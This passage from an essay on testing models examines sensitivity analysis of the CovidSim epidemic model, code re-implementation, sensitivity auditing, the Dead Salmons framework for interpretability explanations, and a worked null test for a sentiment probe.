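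The UK's actual death count rose well above even this wide range. Varying the inputs cannot correct an assumption that stays the same in every run, and the team had kept the restrictions and the initial rate of spread fixed within each scenario. The real epidemic also seems to have started earlier than the model assumed. However, the main message of Imperial's report was that the country would need several measures at once, not that deaths would reach an exact number. That advice may hold across a wide range of death counts. Testing it would have meant finding which assumptions would make a single measure sufficient.

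### Running the code again, and rewriting it

Coveney pointed out that his team could do this work only because Imperial had released the code. The release also let others check whether the code produced the published results. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the code and reproduced the results of the March report.

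Rerunning the code shows that the published numbers came from the model, not from a copying error or an undisclosed adjustment. But if the code contains a mistake, rerunning it will repeat the mistake.

An independent re-implementation can reveal more, because another researcher writes a new program from the published description. If the results differ, either one program has an error or the description leaves out something that matters. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, did this for a model of cooperation by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod. They wrote two separate versions and compared them until they matched, so they could be confident that any remaining problem lay in the original. They found weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and concluded that nobody should trust a simulation until someone has independently replicated it.

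That rule may be too strict for a model meant only to illustrate, but other cases support it. In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) notes that later researchers found an error in the code of an influential model of how scientists divide their work. Janssen found the mismatch between the Long House Valley model's code and its description in the same way.

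Rewriting a program often changes small details by accident. *Models we Can Trust* (2021) proposes changing them on purpose, as an opponent would, by altering the order in which agents act, who is connected to whom, or how individuals behave. For a fitted model, an analyst can similarly train another model that predicts equally well and see whether the explanation changes.

### Sensitivity auditing

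These techniques test the assumptions that someone has thought to vary. Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing to cover the rest, including why someone built the model and whose concerns it leaves out. It has seven rules, which in plain terms are:

1. Check whether the mathematics clarifies the issue or only impresses people.
2. Hunt for assumptions that nobody has stated.
3. Check whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty.
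4. Find the assumptions that matter most before a critic does.
5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Ask whether the calculation addresses the right question, and who loses if it does not.
7. Vary all the uncertain assumptions together.

The "Latinorum" in the paper's title refers to the Latin that elites once used to confuse people rather than inform them. The paper argues that mathematical models can be used the same way, because a model with enough adjustable settings can produce almost any result its owner wants.

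Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit of a Dutch study of power lines. In 2000, the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between living near overhead lines and childhood leukaemia. The government asked RIVM, the institute that later produced the nitrogen model, how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. RIVM calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country that had about 110 cases a year.

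De Jong and colleagues went through the calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which RIVM had not stated. At a workshop that included RIVM's own experts, participants ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the answer and scored how well evidence supported each one. The assumptions with the largest expected effect had the weakest support. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, and if they do not, the number of extra cases is zero.

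"If the link is causal, expect about half an extra case a year" exposes the assumption that power lines cause the cases, which "Power lines cause half a case a year" hides. The experts found that the most troublesome assumptions were in figures RIVM had borrowed from other studies, so a sensitivity analysis that varied only RIVM's own settings would have missed them.

### The Dead Salmons framework

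Méloux and colleagues want similar discipline in research on neural networks. In their paper on dead salmons, they propose treating an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the real one. A researcher has to specify:

- **The questions.** What should the explanation be able to answer, and how much does each question count?
- **The admissible explanations.** What form may it take, such as a weighted sum or a circuit?
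- **The measure of error.** How bad is a wrong answer?

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. Researchers already make these choices, often without saying so:

| Method | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
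| Probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Simple classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is removed? | Parts of the network | Difference in output |
| Causal abstraction | What is the output after copying activity from another run? | Ways of matching a method's steps to places in the network | Wrong predictions |

The two banks show why the choices matter. Suppose the admissible explanations are weighted sums, with one weight for the late payment and one for debt. There are three questions about an applicant who has both problems:

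| Change to the applicant | First bank's penalty | Second bank's penalty | Predicted by (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the late payment | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the debt | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the researcher asks only the first question, any two weights that add up to 10 answer it perfectly at either bank, so (10,0) is as good as (5,5). If the researcher asks all three questions, only (5,5) answers them perfectly at the second bank, and no weighted sum does at the first. The weighted sum with the least squared error at the first bank is about (3.3, 3.3), which gets every answer wrong by about 3.3 points. This error shows that the researcher has allowed the wrong kind of explanation, and adding a term for the combination removes it.

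When several explanations answer every question perfectly, a researcher may be able to separate them by adding questions, but not by removing them, because each explanation will still answer the remaining questions perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues turn this into steps for reporting a result:

1. Specify the behaviour, the inputs, the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error.
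2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Say whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If it does not, report all the ones that tie.
4. Show how much the result changes with different data, random starting points and choices of analysis.
5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about a mechanism, and which rivals remain.

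They do not expect every paper to use the notation, but they think authors should be able to name their choices if asked.

Lee and colleagues assess whether claims from four families of methods can be proved wrong, reproduced and used to predict new behaviour. They conclude that no family fully meets all three standards. Probing does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two, while attention maps fail all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that better reporting alone will not be enough.

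### A worked null test

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher trains a probe to tell from a language model's activations whether a review is positive. The probe classifies 78% of new reviews correctly. Guessing would get 50% right, so the model seems to have contributed 28 percentage points.

The researcher then gives 20 networks with the same structure random weights and trains a new probe on each. The median score is 72%, and none reaches 78%. The p-value is

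p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 20) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher can report that the trained network did better than the random ones. But training added 78 − 72 = 6 of the 28 points, and the other 22 were available without it.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. If one of them had reached 78%, the p-value would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. If none of 100 random networks reached 78%, the p-value would fall to about 0.01, but the gain would still be 6 points if the median stayed at 72%. A small p-value shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is large.

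The researcher must also disclose how many probes they tried. Suppose the model has 12 layers and 78% was the best result among them. A standard correction divides the significance threshold by 12, to about 0.004. A comparison with 20 random networks can't produce a p-value that low, and the researcher would need at least 239. Another option is to take the best layer of each random network too, so that both sides of the comparison get the same number of chances.

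The claim that a probe reads sentiment with 78% accuracy can sound impressive, but readers can't tell from it how well the probe would score if the network had learned nothing. Adding that the probe scores 72% on random networks gives them that comparison, and anyone with the code can try another.

### The tests also rest on assumptions

The choice of null model is itself an assumption. If another researcher keeps the trained word embeddings, randomises only the later layers, and gets a median of 76%, the gain becomes 2 points. Both figures can be right, because the second counts only what the later layers added, but a researcher could report whichever suits their argument. They could also choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. Méloux and colleagues admit that their framework does not prevent this and only requires researchers to report the choice.

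Lo Piano and colleagues accept that critics can attack a sensitivity analysis by disputing which inputs the analyst varied and over what ranges. Coveney's team did not vary 880 of CovidSim's settings. Many, such as those for vaccination, were irrelevant at the time, but excluding them was still a judgement. The team published the full list with the reasons for including or excluding each setting, so a critic can pick one and test it.

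This objection shows that every test depends on assumptions, but some tests are still less arbitrary than others. A researcher who chooses the null model before seeing the results is less able to pick one that favours a particular conclusion. Reporting several null models also leaves readers with less to take on trust.

### Exploratory work needs more freedom

Strict reporting rules could also stifle discovery. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting", the engineers only needed a suspicion to follow up, and a p-value would have added little. Méloux and colleagues agree that their framework is not meant for work that generates hypotheses. They also exclude studies of what people understand from an explanation; those studies need different tests.

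Simulations of scientific communities show how testing can follow exploration. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's models suggested that a community of scientists can do worse when its members share more information. Later researchers found that this result held for only a small part of the relevant range of settings and disappeared when they changed some of the simplifying assumptions. Šešelja argues that an untested model of this kind shows that something is possible but leaves the conditions unclear. The later work, which would not have existed without the first models, supplied some of those conditions.

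The freedom to explore becomes a problem when researchers present a lead as a finding. They can avoid this by labelling the lead a hypothesis and testing it on data they did not use to find it.

### Disclosure can be rhetoric too

An organisation can also use openness to persuade. It could publish hundreds of pages that nobody will read, or admit to small uncertainties and keep quiet about large ones.

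Lo Piano and colleagues find something like persuasion in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The standard error published with each country's score gives an appearance of openness but does not cover decisions about whom to test. In past rounds, some countries left out more than 5% of their potential participants, such as pupils with special needs or recent immigrants, exceeding the limit set by PISA's designers. Outside researchers asked for tests of how such choices affect the rankings, but Lo Piano and colleagues report that these requests went unanswered.

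Exaggerating uncertainty can also serve someone's interests. A company that opposes a regulation might stress every doubt about the regulator's model to try to defeat the regulation. So a long list of caveats doesn't prove that the person presenting it is honest.

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and regulators could require proof of a sensitivity analysis. This would help with modellers who skip the analysis, but Saltelli and colleagues had already found that many did only a perfunctory one despite existing guidelines. The requirement would therefore have to cover the assumptions most likely to overturn the conclusion, and someone other than the modeller should help choose them.

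A reader can apply the same standard by looking for admissions that make the author's result less impressive. If an author writes only that "country X ranks ninth, with a standard error of 3 points," readers learn little about whether to trust the ranking. A minister trying to decide whether a fall of three places means anything could use a fuller statement, such as "depending on whom we count and how we score the answers, country X could rank anywhere from fifth to twentieth."
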